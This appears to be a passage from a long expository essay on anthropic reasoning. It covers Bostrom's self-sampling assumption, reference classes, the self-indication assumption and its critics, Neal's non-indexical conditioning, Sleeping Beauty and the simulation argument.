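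Even from Adam's point of view, his resolution is only a sign that a deer will come, as a falling barometer is a sign of rain, and does not cause it to come. Bostrom makes the same point about UN++. We may have the power to set up such a government, and reason to expect no bursts if we do, but it does not follow that we can prevent bursts. He adds that anyone who accepts SSA should think it astronomically unlikely that we will ever be in a position to carry out the plan. The Principal Principle makes an exception for people with information that the objective chances leave out, and Joe has such information because he knows that he comes first.

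Bostrom argues that SSA can mislead Adam and still be a good rule. He made the same argument about the Cro-Magnon, and here he illustrates it with a dungeon of a hundred prisoners, ninety in cells painted blue on the outside and ten in cells painted red. If they all follow SSA and bet that their cell is blue, ninety win and the other ten are merely unlucky, like Adam and Eve.

This disposes of the psychic powers, but Eve should still regard pregnancy as next to impossible, which Bostrom finds "deeply counterintuitive". Leslie would tell her to worry, because he thinks SSA works smoothly only if the future is already as good as settled. Bostrom replies that SSA's conclusion is no easier to accept if we suppose Eve's world is deterministic. Ćirković suggested that the cases are less troubling because nobody could be certain enough of the set-up. UN++ would have to know, for instance, that no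 aliens exist anywhere and that no later government will abandon the plan. Bostrom suspects that realistic numbers would only make the oddity smaller and harder to notice.

### Sampling moments instead of people

The self-sampling assumption (SSA) gives odd results only when the hypotheses differ over how many observers there will be, unlike in the dungeon thought experiment, where the number is fixed. The width of the reference class also matters only when the number varies, so Bostrom suspected that the choice of class caused the odd results. He could have removed them by adopting the self-indication assumption (SIA), but he rejected it because it would let a philosopher settle questions of physics without an experiment.

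In the tenth chapter, *Observation Selection Theory*, Bostrom replaces observers with observer-moments, which are short stretches of one observer's experience. The strong self-sampling assumption is that you should reason as if your present observer-moment were randomly selected from all the observer-moments in its reference class. In his first example, Mr Amnesiac, the only person who ever exists, spends two hours in one room and then one hour in another, and forgets everything almost at once. At any time he should assign a probability of 2/3 to being in the first room, because two thirds of his observer-moments occur there. The result is the same whether a moment lasts five seconds or an hour, as long as all moments are equally long.

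Sampling observer-moments instead of observers does not by itself weaken the doomsday argument. A forum post, *Doomsday Argument with Strong Self-Sampling Assumption*, contends that the argument becomes sharper if one samples observations instead of people. The change lets Bostrom put one person's earlier and later moments in different reference classes.

Bostrom shows the effect on the incubator. His coin makes two men on heads and a single black-bearded man on tails, but the figures here keep the earlier labels, with one man on heads and two on tails. Everyone spends an hour in the dark and then an hour with the lights on, and each hour of each man's time counts as one observer-moment. There are then two observer-moments on heads and four on tails, and in either case there is exactly one in which a man knows his beard is black. If all the observer-moments belong to one reference class,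 the chance of being that one is 1/2 on heads and 1/4 on tails, so a man who sees that his beard is black should have a credence of 2/3 in heads. This is the same kind of shift as in the doomsday argument.

Bostrom then splits the reference class. The moments in the dark, which are all alike, form one class, while the moment that has seen a black beard and the moment that has seen a white beard each form their own. Every moment in the black-bearded man's class now sees a black beard, so the probability of seeing one is 1 on either heads or tails, and his credence in heads stays at 1/2.

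This contradicts Bostrom's earlier argument in the book that nobody can coherently answer 1/2 both before and after the lights go on. That argument assumed that the man only gains information when he sees his beard. Bostrom now says that the man also loses some. In the dark he knew "this moment is one that is ignorant of its beard colour", and in the light that is no longer true. So he need not reach his new credence by updating his old credences on "my beard is black" alone. Bostrom claims only that this makes separate reference classes permissible.

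A bookmaker could exploit this change in credence without risk. In the dark, the man's credence in heads, given that his beard is black, is 2/3, but he knows that it will be 1/2 if he sees a black beard. So in the dark he would pay about 67p for a ticket that returns £1 on heads, with a refund if his beard turns out to be white. With the lights on, a black-bearded man would sell the ticket for 50p. A bookmaker who bought and sold at those prices would make 17p from every black-bearded man and lose nothing on the white-bearded ones. On Bostrom's account, neither price is a mistake, because the two come from observer-moments with different information, but the black-bearded man still loses money.

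### The observation equation

Bostrom puts the theory into one formula, which he calls the observation equation:

P_α(h | e) = (1/γ) × Σ [ P_α(w_σ) / |Ω_σ ∩ Ω(w_σ)| ], summed over every σ in Ω_h ∩ Ω_e

γ = Σ [ P_α(w_σ) / |Ω_σ ∩ Ω(w_σ)| ], summed over every σ in Ω_e

The symbols have these meanings:

- α is the observer-moment doing the reasoning, and P_α gives its credences.
- h is the hypothesis and e is the evidence.
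- Ω_h and Ω_e are the sets of possible observer-moments of which h and e are true. If h is about the world, such as "the coin fell heads", Ω_h contains every observer-moment in every possible world where it did.
- σ stands for each of the possible observer-moments in turn.
- w_σ is the possible world that contains σ, and P_α(w_σ) is the prior credence that α gives to that world.
- Ω_σ is the set of possible observer-moments in the same reference class as σ.
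- Ω(w_σ) is the set of all observer-moments in σ's world.
- ∩ means "the members common to both sets", and the vertical bars mean "the number of members". So |Ω_σ ∩ Ω(w_σ)| is the number of observer-moments in σ's own world that share its class.
- γ is the total that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The blog post *Bostrom's observation equation* (2016) interprets the fraction inside the sum as the prior probability of "being" σ, found by dividing the probability of σ's world equally among the observer-moments there that share σ's reference class. On this reading, the whole equation is ordinary conditional probability, the probability that h is true and one has this evidence divided by the probability that one has this evidence at all.

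For the black-bearded man with the lights on, each world has a prior of 1/2. With a single reference class, the heads term is 1/2 ÷ 2 = 1/4 and the tails term is 1/2 ÷ 4 = 1/8. Their sum, γ, is 3/8, so his credence in heads is 1/4 ÷ 3/8 = 2/3. With split classes, each term is 1/2 ÷ 1 = 1/2, so γ is 1 and his credence in heads is 1/2.

Eve's case works the same way. For simplicity, we can count one moment per person. If her descendants are in her class, the half of her credence that goes to pregnancy is divided among billions of people, so almost none of it goes to her and Adam. If she leaves them out, each half is divided between only her and Adam, and her risk of pregnancy is again one half. Narrowing the class also returns the deer's probability to one in ten thousand and the gamma-ray burst's to 90%, and it raises Joe's from 0 to 10%.

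The doomsday argument also depends on the choice of reference class. In the worked example, the probability of the smaller total rose from 5% to 98% because the larger total put a thousand times as many people in your class. If your class contains only people whose situation is like yours, and there are equally many of them on either hypothesis, the probability stays at 5%. In his *Anthropic Preprint Archive*, Bostrom says he thinks the doomsday result is not valid and refers readers to this chapter. The chapter supports the weaker verdict he gives elsewhere, that the argument is inconclusive. Someone who prefers the widest class, and is willing to accept the serpent's advice, can still get 98% from the same equation.

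### How wide the class should be

Even if narrowing the reference class removes the paradoxes, Bostrom does not narrow it until it holds only observer-moments that cannot tell themselves apart. That rule is simple and not arbitrary, and it gives 1/2 in the incubator, but he rejects it because it brings back the problem he began with. If everyone in your class has exactly your experience, then everyone in it observes 2.7 kelvin on both T1 and T2, and the measurement supports neither theory. The rule also fails in Blackbeards and Whitebeards, since every member of the class sees a black beard whether the coin lands heads or tails.

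| Credence | Everyone in one class | Only identical experiences | What Bostrom wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incubator: heads, after seeing a black beard | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Eve's risk of pregnancy | under one in a billion | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Doomsday: the smaller total | 98% | 5% | 5% |
| Blackbeards and Whitebeards: heads, after seeing a black beard | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| T1, after measuring 2.7 kelvin (prior 1/2) | nearly 1 | 1/2 | nearly 1 |

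Neither extreme gives the results in the last column, so the reference class has to lie somewhere between them. Bostrom requires its members to be "relevantly similar" but admits that he has no exact definition of relevance.

The two beard cases show how much depends on the choice of reference class. In Blackbeards and Whitebeards, the man who sees a black beard must share a class with those who see white ones, but in the incubator he must not. If the two men with the lights on shared a class there, a black beard would have a probability of 1 on heads and 1/2 on tails, and the credence of 2/3 in heads would return. Bostrom points out that the white-bearded man in the incubator can deduce how the coin fell, so he is no longer wondering about it. He tentatively considers a related principle, that people should follow the rule with the largest expected share of users who turn out to be right.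 Eve's descendants already know that she had a child, so perhaps they are not applying the rule at all. But he recognizes that it is hard to say when two people are following the same rule, and that working out who will be right requires the credences the rule was supposed to supply.

Suppose we nevertheless exclude everyone who already knows the answer. If the possible totals are 200 billion and 200 trillion, anyone born after the first 200 billion knows that the larger total is true. Excluding them leaves 200 billion people in the reference class on either hypothesis, so there is no doomsday shift. Now add a third possible total of 2 trillion. People born between the first 200 billion and 2 trillion no longer know which total is right, so they rejoin the class, and this restores part of the shift. This is a problem because the probability of early extinction should not depend on how many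 possible totals we choose to list.

Bostrom's strongest defence, in the book's last chapter, is that the cosmological inference doesn't need a carefully chosen reference class. On T1 most observations cluster tightly around 2.7 kelvin, while the errors of freak observers are spread thinly over every possible value. Widening the narrowest class just enough to include moments with slightly different readings therefore favours T1 strongly. The doomsday argument and the serpent's advice hold only for a special set of classes. He proposes this as a test of scientific rigour: the less an inference depends on the choice of reference class, the more we should trust it.

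The test is a good one, but some scientific uses pass it less easily. Suppose a physical constant could have had any value in a wide range, and compare a theory with one universe to a theory with many universes that together cover the range. If life is possible only in a tiny part of the range, our existence supports the many-universe theory, because a single universe would probably have been empty. If life is possible throughout the range, Bostrom says that observing one particular value gives that theory no significant support, since most observers in the many universes would see other values. But this assumes that those observers belong in our reference class. He knows of no clear reason to exclude them, though anyone who did exclude them would reach the opposite conclusion. In *Resolving the observer reference class problem in cosmology* (2017), likewise, the assumption that we are typical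 could, in principle, help to settle when an observation confirms a multiverse. The paper derives this assumption from equal probabilities over some specified class.

Bostrom expects the choice of reference class to remain partly subjective, like the choice of a prior. Most Bayesians accept that two reasonable people can start with different credences about what the world is like, even after unlimited reflection, and that some starting credences are still unreasonable. Bostrom asks why beliefs about one's own place in the world should be any different. Armstrong later connected the choice of class to whom an agent cares about, and Reducing Suffering's *Anthropics without Reference Classes* proposes doing without the classes.

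Choosing a reference class is only partly like choosing a prior. People with different priors usually agree about how strongly evidence counts, so they tend to converge as they collect more of it, but the reference class itself determines how strongly evidence counts. In the doomsday example, two people who both start at 5% and know that about 60 billion humans came before them can end at 5% and 98%. A more accurate count of past births would not bring them closer together.

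## The self-indication assumption and other rivals

Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), the choice of reference class does not affect the result, so people who agree on their priors and on the facts cannot reach probabilities as far apart as 5% and 98%. Bostrom still rejected SIA because of its implications for cosmology, and much of the later debate is about how bad those implications are.

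### The case for SIA

Dennis Dieks, who first had the idea that the doomsday shift cancels, does not present himself as a supporter of SIA. Dieks (2001), in *The Probability of Doom*, calls the doomsday argument "formally valid, but ineffective". Bayes's rule determines how far your credence in early extinction should move when you take your date of birth into account, but not what that credence should be beforehand. Dieks (2005), in *Reasoning About the Future*, adds that people who estimate a risk in the ordinary way already know what year it is, and rely on that knowledge when they use the estimate to make predictions. The 5% is therefore the credence of someone who knows her place in history. If she forgot the date, her credences should change drastically, and she should return to 5% when she learned it again.

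Dieks insists that this follows without SIA. In his *Preprint archive*, Bostrom calls Dieks a "closet supporter" of SIA who would vigorously deny it. The calculation supports Bostrom, since someone who has forgotten the date can return to 5% only from the credence that SIA prescribes. But Dieks derives that credence from the meaning of ordinary estimates, with no premise about possible people.

The physicist Ken Olum defends SIA in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (2000), using a larger version of the incubator. God tosses a fair coin, makes ten people on heads and a thousand on tails, and puts each in a numbered room. A follower of SSA starts with a credence of 1/2 in heads. She then discovers that she is in one of the first ten rooms. This was certain to happen on heads but had a chance of only 1/100 on tails, so she becomes 99% sure of heads. A follower of SIA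 starts out 99% sure of tails, and the same discovery lowers her credence in tails to 1/2.

If God had made both groups, everyone would agree with the second calculation. You would think you were probably in the large group until you saw your room number, and then you would think you were equally likely to be in either. Olum proposes treating groups that might have existed like groups that do exist.

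He supports this with two experiments that recruit from a large pool of volunteers. In one, the experimenter tosses the coin and draws ten people at random if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, so being drawn is good evidence of tails. In the other, she has promised you a place however the coin lands, so taking part is no evidence about the coin. Olum thinks creation resembles the random draw, because every person God makes can reason in the same way, while at most nine others could share your guarantee if the coin fell heads. To compare creation to the guaranteed place instead, you would have to hold that God was bound to create you in particular.

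The analogy is weakest in its use of a pool, because the volunteers exist before the draw but nobody exists before God's toss. In their 2003 reply to Olum, *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, Bostrom and Ćirković see no reason why your existence alone should favour worlds with more observers. They also say that SSA needs no "stochastic time-traveling stork" to hand out places in the world, since "as if one were a random sample" is only shorthand for certain credences. A supporter of SIA can likewise say that the pool is only shorthand for certain credences.

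Olum's other arguments do not depend on it. In one, a coin toss produces ten billion people if it lands tails and some smaller number, N, if it lands heads. If N is zero, your existence proves that the coin landed tails. Under SIA, your credence in heads falls smoothly towards zero as N shrinks, but under SSA it stays at 1/2 as long as N is at least one, then drops abruptly to zero when N is zero.

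In another case, God makes ten humans on heads, and on tails the same ten humans plus 990 chimpanzees. You are human. Under SSA you should be nearly certain of heads if chimpanzees belong in your reference class and give it 1/2 if they don't, so you need to know how clever chimpanzees are even though you know you aren't one. Under SIA the answer is 1/2 either way. The statistician Radford Neal proves the general result. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, considers two equally probable hypotheses, A and B, and counts the observers on each who have exactly your evidence. Call these numbers D(A) and D(B). Under SIA:

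P(A | your evidence) = D(A) / (D(A) + D(B))

SIA's weighting multiplies by the size of the reference class and the random pick divides by it, so the size cancels. The class only has to include everyone who could have had your evidence.

Weighting by size is uncontroversial in some parts of physics. Suppose you find a radioactive nucleus in the laboratory and learn its age. If you divided the probability of each possible lifetime by its length, as Gott in effect does, you would conclude that the nucleus will probably decay sooner than physics predicts, because you would have ignored the fact that long-lived nuclei are more likely to be around for you to find. Olum points out that correcting for this cancels the division and gives the right answer, as in the doomsday case. But all those nuclei exist, so the example does not show that merely possible observers should be weighted in the same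 way.

SIA also handles known chances well. Once you know your room number, you give the fair coin 1/2, and Eve and Quantum Joe likewise assign the ordinary chances. Only someone who doesn't yet know which room she is in has the strange credence of 99% in tails. Hardly anyone is that ignorant of their place in human history, though everyone is ignorant of their place among all the observers in the cosmos.

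### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom's objection uses that ignorance. He imagines that by 2100 physicists have narrowed the search for a theory of everything to two candidates. On T1 the universe holds a trillion trillion observers, and on T2 it holds a trillion trillion trillion. Both universes are finite, and considerations of symmetry favour neither. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment that will refute one of the theories when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because T2 has a trillion times as many observers and so, by SIA, is already a trillion times more likely.

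Bostrom and Ćirković think this nearly proves that SIA is absurd. Olum accepts that the philosopher is right, if the theories were about equally credible to begin with. If a single agreed theory implied many universes, some a trillion times larger than others, nobody would object to concluding that we live in a large one.

Olum then tries to soften the result by questioning the proviso. Suppose a stranger promises you ten dollars tomorrow for one dollar today. You refuse, so you must think the chance that he will pay is below 10%. You would also refuse if he promised ten million dollars, so you must think the chance that he would pay that is below one in ten million. Your trust has to fall at least as fast as the offer rises, or some offer would be large enough for you to accept. Olum suggests that perhaps a theory should likewise lose credence in proportion to the size of the universe it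 implies. Without some such penalty, a crank who believed that every planet had 10^(10^100) copies on "other planes" could cite that number in his favour and overwhelm every scientist's doubts.

Bostrom and Ćirković think the analogy is weak. Scientists who value simplicity try to avoid extra assumptions, not extra matter, and cosmologists don't object to enormous universes. Even if Olum were right about size, the example could be changed so that in the year 2200 physicists must choose between T3 and T4, which agree about the size of the universe but differ in how densely observers fill it. T4 predicts a trillion times as many observers. The same philosopher announces that T3 has one chance in a trillion of being true. The physicists offer him a bet on an experiment, in which he wins a thousand dollars if the result favours T4 and pays ten thousand if it favours T3. The result favours T3.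 The experiment has one chance in a million of misleading them, so the philosopher's odds against T3 drop from a trillion to one to a million to one, and he happily bets again.

Olum could penalise theories for the number of observers instead of for size. That would deal with T3 and T4, but it would also exactly cancel SIA's weighting and so restore the doomsday argument. I think this is the best point in the reply, because it means SIA can't block the doomsday argument without also affecting which cosmological theories we favour.

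The bet is less persuasive because Bostrom and Ćirković chose the experiment's outcome. If T3 and T4 are equally probable, half of the possible worlds contain a philosopher who loses his money. But if we count the possible observers who might take such a bet, all but about one in a trillion live under T4 and win. This repeats the incubator dispute with a trillion in place of two, so it gives someone who sided with SIA there no new reason to change her mind. She may well accept the philosopher's arrogance if that lets her avoid reference classes and the problem of Adam's deer.

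The exchange also covers quantum mechanics. On the many-worlds interpretation, a quantum coin toss produces both of God's groups, so even followers of SSA would agree that the doomsday shift disappears. Olum finds it strange that the risk of extinction should depend on how one interprets quantum mechanics. Bostrom and Ćirković would rather make use of the dependence. Suppose a theory gives a probability of 10^−30 to a history with 10^50 observers, and nearly all the remaining probability to a history with 10^10 observers. If only one history happens, it is very unlikely to be the crowded one, but if both happen, nearly all observers are in the crowded one. Finding out which history we were in would therefore be evidence about whether the other existed.

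### When the expected population is infinite

SIA multiplies the credence in each possible population by its size, then divides by the total. That total is the expected population, which may be infinite. Suppose you give credence 1/2 to a population of two billion, 1/4 to four billion, 1/8 to eight billion and so on. These credences add up to 1, but after the weighting, each of the infinitely many possibilities contributes one billion to the total. The total is therefore infinite, and the calculation can't produce a set of credences.

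If we consider only humanity, the problem goes away because your birth rank cancels SIA's weighting towards larger populations. But nobody knows their rank among all observers in the cosmos, so the weighting remains. It favours any theory with infinitely many observers over every finite theory, however little you believed the infinite theory beforehand, and it gives no way to choose between two infinite theories. Neal notes that SIA appears to favour an infinite universe infinitely. Olum's penalty for size would not help much, since a penalty proportional to size would reduce the credence of an infinite universe to zero. A supporter of SIA would then be certain that the universe is finite rather than infinite, still without having made any astronomical observations.

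SSA has its own difficulty with infinite universes, but its followers can at least suspend judgement about whether the universe is infinite.

### Presumption without SIA, and Bostrom's hybrid

Haggstrom (2022), in *Another presumptuous philosopher*, argues that SSA is also presumptuous, and doubts that there is a third option. An example from Neal shows how SSA can be presumptuous. Suppose you are sure that there will never be more than 10^12 humans, but you think that Jupiter may have intelligent beings, 10^16 of them if they exist. If they would belong in your reference class, then under SSA the fact that you are human divides the odds that they exist by ten thousand, without any observation of Jupiter.

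The same trouble appears in Extreme Sleeping Beauty, where tails leads to a very large number of wakings, say a million. If Beauty reasons as those who answer 1/3 do, she is almost certain of tails when she wakes. If she answers 1/2 and then learns that this is her first waking, Bayes's rule makes her 99.9999% confident of heads, even if the researchers haven't tossed the coin yet. A LessWrong post, *the unpresumptuous philosopher*, finds the two results equally unintuitive. It argues that presumption therefore cannot count only against SIA, and that people who had treated it as the main objection should move towards SIA.

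That would follow if SSA and SIA were the only options. Bostrom also thought both results absurd, and in 2007 he offered his hybrid model to avoid them. In this model, Beauty gives heads a probability of 1/2 when she wakes, and still does after she learns that it is Monday. Bostrom blocks the usual update to 2/3 by putting her moments before and after the news in different reference classes, as he did in the incubator case.

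The hybrid gives the answer many people would give before thinking about the problem for long. But if Sleeping Beauty follows it, a bookmaker can profit from her without risk, as one could from the bearded man. Neal calls her unchanged credence a "non-reaction to new information" and also objects to the narrow reference classes behind it.

### Full non-indexical conditioning

Neal wants to give up both assumptions. His rule, full non-indexical conditioning, takes into account everything you remember, down to your opinion of rice pudding, but uses only the fact that *someone* in the universe has those memories, not that this person is you. In a universe of moderate size, leaving that out loses nothing, because your memories are so detailed that almost certainly only one person has them.

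In Sleeping Beauty, her credence depends on the details of her experience. Her wakings on Monday and Tuesday might differ in small ways, such as her pulse or the path of a fly on the wall. If the chance that a given waking exactly matches her present experience is a tiny number ε, then the chance that such a waking happens is ε on heads and almost exactly 2ε on tails, so her credence in heads should be 1/3. If she learns that it is Monday, it rises to 1/2. The doomsday shift also disappears, because the chance that a person with your memories and your birth rank exists doesn't depend on how many people come later.

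To test this answer, Neal adds a prince who sleeps in the same room as Beauty. The researchers wake him on both days, however the coin lands. When he sees Beauty awake, he should give heads a probability of 1/3, because he had an even chance of finding her awake if the coin landed heads and was certain to if it landed tails. The two can talk and have the same information, so Neal cannot see how she could accept the prince's reasoning and still answer 1/2 for herself. A defender of 1/2 might say that the prince could have found Beauty asleep, while she could never have found herself asleep, so only he has learnt something. It isn't obvious that this difference still justifies different answers once the two have talked.

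If Beauty and the prince put all their wakings into one reference class, SSA makes them agree on a probability of 2/5 for heads. If they add a large number of other people's wakings, the answer is about 1/3. SSA therefore gives 1/2 in Sleeping Beauty only with a narrow reference class, whereas the usual doomsday argument needs a wide one.

Companions also bear on the presumptuous philosopher thought experiment. Leslie had objected to SIA using a theory of the astronomer L. S. Marochnik, on which planets form only in a special zone of the galaxy. Suppose the zone contains one star in a hundred, a rival theory has planets everywhere, and the two theories are equally probable before SIA is applied. If we then discover that the Sun lies in the zone, Leslie thinks this must strongly support Marochnik's theory. Under SSA, the odds become 100 to 1 in its favour. Under SIA, its odds start at 1 to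 100 because it implies fewer observers, and the discovery only makes them even.

Neal imagines that a dozen intelligent plasma beings live in the atmosphere of every star. Those in the Sun learn that it has an inhabited planet, which counts against Marochnik's theory, and then that it lies in the zone, which cancels this out. They end at even odds, like someone who finds a fish in an acidic lake and wonders whether its species lives only in acidic lakes. We would have the same evidence as they do, so SSA's odds of 100 to 1 for the theory look wrong. If humans and star-beings share a reference class, they can agree on 100 to 1, but only because the star-beings favoured the theory from the start, on the ground that it makes them less unusual. And if every star had trillions of these beings, SSA would put everyone at even odds, even though their number should be irrelevant to how planets form.

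This supports the philosopher's reasoning about T3 and T4, the pair that Bostrom and Ćirković designed to block Olum's reply. Neal admits that some unease may remain when the factor is a trillion rather than a hundred. He thinks the thought experiment with T1 and T2, which differ in the size of the universe, is too remote from anything we understand to support a conclusion either way.

Neal's own rule, full non-indexical conditioning, has trouble with large universes. A human brain has about 10^11 neurons, and if each stores a single bit, there are about 10^30,000,000,000 possible sets of memories. In a universe much larger than that, someone with your memories almost certainly exists whatever the laws of physics are. The rule then no longer favours still larger universes, which is an improvement on SIA. But observations also no longer help us choose between theories, as in the Big World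 problem that led Bostrom to SSA. Neal mostly sets such universes aside, which is hard to accept if, as Bostrom and Ćirković say, most cosmologists probably think the universe is infinite.

The same difficulty arises on a smaller scale for Beauty. Suppose her wakings are identical except for the fly, which is equally likely to crawl up or down each time. Before she looks, the rule gives heads a probability of 1/2, since someone with her experience exists on either outcome. The chance that she sees the fly crawl up at least once is 1/2 on heads and 3/4 on tails, when she wakes twice, so if she sees it crawl up, her credence in heads falls to 2/5. If she sees it crawl down, her credence also falls to 2/5. She can therefore predict the change before she looks, which Bayesian updating should rule out. Neal would answer that identical wakings are arguably impossible, and that a real Beauty notices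 so many details that her credence in heads is 1/3 from the first moment. That makes the fault negligible in practice, though a rule for rational credence should perhaps not depend on how many details she notices.

| Position | Heads, on waking | Heads, on learning it is Monday | What its supporters must accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSA, with only Beauty's wakings in the class | 1/2 | 2/3 | Confidence about a coin that nobody may have tossed yet, and disagreement with the prince |
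| SSA, with all human wakings in the class | about 1/3 | about 1/2 | The doomsday shift and the serpent's advice to Eve |
| Bostrom's hybrid | 1/2 | 1/2 | Sure losses to a bookmaker, and no exact rule for choosing the class |
| SIA | 1/3 | 1/2 | The presumptuous philosopher, and certainty that the universe is infinite if that has any credence at all |
| Neal's full non-indexical conditioning | 1/3 | 1/2 | The philosopher's verdict on T3 and T4, and observations that cannot test theories in a large enough universe |

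## The simulation argument of 2003

The rules compared so far disagree when rival hypotheses imply different numbers of observers. Bostrom's simulation argument mostly avoids that dispute. It combines a much weaker sampling principle with estimates of what future computers could do. Bostrom concludes that anyone who expects our descendants to run great numbers of simulations of their ancestors cannot consistently be confident of not living in one.

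Bostrom (2025) recalls in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* that he spent a couple of years trying a rough version of the argument on colleagues at conference coffee breaks, and that they found it quite interesting and then changed the subject. While he was a lecturer at Yale, he realized on a walk to the gym that he could make the argument rigorous, and he had its structure by the end of his workout. A first draft, *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* (Bostrom, 2001), aimed the argument at a "transhumanist dogma", the belief that we have a significant chance of becoming posthumans who run such simulations.

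### The three claims

A civilisation is posthuman, in Bostrom's sense, once it has most of the technology that we can already show to be consistent with physical law and with limits on materials and energy. An ancestor-simulation is a computer simulation of the whole mental history of humankind, detailed enough for the people in it to be conscious. In the published paper, Bostrom (2003), in *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?*, argues that at least one of these claims is true:

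1. The fraction of human-level civilisations that reach a posthuman stage is very close to zero.
2. The fraction of posthuman civilisations interested in running ancestor-simulations is very close to zero.
3. The fraction of all people with our kind of experiences who live in a simulation is very close to one.

The simulation argument does not establish the simulation hypothesis, which is that we are living in a simulation. Someone who is sure that every advanced civilisation destroys itself can accept the argument and still reject the hypothesis.

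People often confuse the simulation argument with the claim that we live in a simulation, and headlines have added to the confusion. Bostrom (2003), in the newspaper article *The Simulation Argument*, says he does not claim to show that readers are in a simulation, but the article is subtitled "Why the Probability that You Are Living in a Matrix is Quite High". *Prominent people have more reason to believe we live in a simulation* (Felton, 2026) quotes Elon Musk's 2016 remark that the odds of our living in "base reality" are one in billions, because billions of computers will probably be able to run games as rich as the real world. Musk assumes that civilisations survive and want to run such games, both of which Bostrom leaves open.

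### Minds on computers, and what they would cost

Bostrom assumes, without arguing for it, that a computer running a suitable program would be conscious. Philosophers call this substrate-independence, meaning that a mind does not depend on the material it runs on. He needs only a weak version of the assumption. It must be true, but it need not be a necessary truth, and he does not assume that anything that behaves like a person has experiences. It is enough if copying the brain's computational processes in fine detail, say down to individual synapses (the junctions between nerve cells), would produce experience. Chemicals smaller than a synapse may matter too, provided they affect experience only through the brain's computations. A reader who thinks that only living tissue can be conscious will reject the argument here, because simulations would then contain no observers.

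The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a human brain performs about 10^14 operations per second, scaling up from a piece of the retina whose work engineers had already reproduced. Bostrom estimated 10^16 to 10^17 from the number of synapses and how often they fire. The senses deliver only about 10^8 bits per second, so simulating their input would add almost nothing to the computation required.

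To cost a whole human history, Bostrom multiplies the number of people by the length of their lives. His draft has 100 billion people living 50 years each. A year has about 30 million seconds, so:

10^11 people × 50 years × 3 × 10^7 seconds × 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second ≈ 10^34 to 10^37 operations

Bostrom's published estimate for simulating all of human history is 10^33 to 10^36 operations, which seems to be ten times too low. (In the draft he put a year at three million seconds.) He says that an error of several orders of magnitude would not matter much, and estimates of the computing power that could be available support him. The engineer Eric Drexler had outlined a computer the size of a sugar cube that would perform 10^21 instructions per second, and another author's rough figure for a computer with the mass of a large planet was 10^42. At the corrected upper estimate, the cited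 planet-mass computer could simulate all of human history in about fifteen millionths of a second. Using only a millionth of its capacity, it would still finish a history every fifteen seconds, or about two million a year, and a posthuman civilisation might build a great many such machines.

These figures cover brains but not the world around them. Bostrom agrees that simulating the universe down to the quantum level is infeasible without new physics, but the simulators would need only enough detail to keep the inhabitants from noticing anything odd. They could leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior, store distant stars in compressed form, and fill in what an electron microscope shows when somebody uses one. Computers are harder to fake because their users can check the results of processes too small to see, so the simulation might have to model computers down to individual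 logic elements. If something went wrong, the simulators could edit the memories of whoever had noticed, or go back a few seconds and rerun the simulation from there.

### The simulated fraction

The formula uses six quantities:

- f_p is the fraction of human-level technological civilisations that survive to reach a posthuman stage.
- N is the average number of ancestor-simulations that a posthuman civilisation runs.
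- H is the average number of individuals who live in a civilisation before it becomes posthuman.
- f_I is the fraction of posthuman civilisations that are interested in running ancestor-simulations, or that contain at least some interested individuals with the means to run a significant number.
- N_I is the average number of ancestor-simulations that those interested civilisations run.
- f_sim is the fraction of all observers with human-type experiences who live in simulations.

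For each civilisation at our level, there are on average H people living unsimulated lives before the posthuman stage. There are also f_p × N simulated histories, each with H people in it. The simulated fraction is therefore:

f_sim = (f_p × N × H) / (f_p × N × H + H)

H appears in every term and cancels. This takes simulated histories to be as populous as real ones on average, a step that Bostrom and a co-author, Kulczycki, corrected in 2011. Since only interested civilisations run simulations, N equals f_I × N_I, which gives:

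f_sim = (f_p × f_I × N_I) / (f_p × f_I × N_I + 1)

Suppose that one civilisation in ten becomes posthuman, that one in a hundred of those runs ancestor-simulations, and that each of these runs a million. Then one civilisation in a thousand runs simulations, so there are a million simulated histories for every thousand real ones, and f_sim is 1,000 / 1,001, or about 99.9%. The next table keeps the number of simulations at a million per simulating civilisation and varies how many civilisations run them.

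| Share of all civilisations that run simulations (f_p × f_I) | Simulated fraction (f_sim) |
|---|---|
| One in ten | 99.999% |
| One in a thousand | 99.9% |
| One in a million | 50% |
| One in a billion | 0.1% |

The simulated fraction stays below one half only if f_p × f_I is less than one in a million, which requires at least one of the two fractions to be below one in a thousand. If each civilization ran a trillion simulations, at least one fraction would have to be below one in a million. Since f_sim stays low only if survival or interest is extraordinarily rare, ordinary doubts about whether our descendants would bother to simulate us are not enough.

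In an infinite universe, the fraction of observers who are simulated has no definite value, and neither do the fractions SSA relies on. Bostrom set this problem aside in 2003, but in the FAQ he proposes counting observers inside a sphere centred on the computer that ultimately runs our simulation and finding the value the fraction approaches as the sphere grows.

### From a fraction of people to one's own credence

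Knowing that almost everyone like you lives in a simulation does not yet tell you how confident to be that you do. For this Bostrom uses what he calls a bland indifference principle:

Cr(SIM | f_sim = x) = x

If you know that a fraction x of all observers with human-type experiences live in simulations, and nothing suggests that your own experiences are more or less likely to be simulated than other observers', your credence that you are in a simulation should be x.

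The principle is easiest to accept if all the minds are exactly alike, because then nothing in your experience could indicate which one is yours. Bostrom thinks it also holds for people whose experiences differ. Suppose some percentage of the population carries a certain sequence in its "junk" DNA, with no effect that anyone could notice without a laboratory test. If you have not been tested, your credence that you carry the sequence should equal that percentage, even though the carriers all lead different lives from the non-carriers and from one another.

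Bostrom adds a betting argument like the one about the prisoners in the dungeon. If nearly everyone is simulated and everyone bets that they are, nearly everyone wins. He also considers a series of worlds in which the simulated share rises towards 100%. In a world where everybody is simulated, you could deduce that you are. He argues that it is plausible that your credence should rise towards certainty along with the share, instead of staying low until everyone is simulated.

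The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2011) objected to this last argument as a slippery slope in an email exchange that he posted on his blog. Bostrom replied that he was not treating nearby cases as equivalent, only asking that credence change smoothly as the situation does. He asked what Schwitzgebel would say about a person moved in and out of a simulation on alternate days without noticing. Such a person would do poorly by betting every day that he was not in a simulation. The case supports the principle well where the evidence is the same on both kinds of day, but whether simulated and unsimulated people have the same evidence is one of the main points that later critics disputed.

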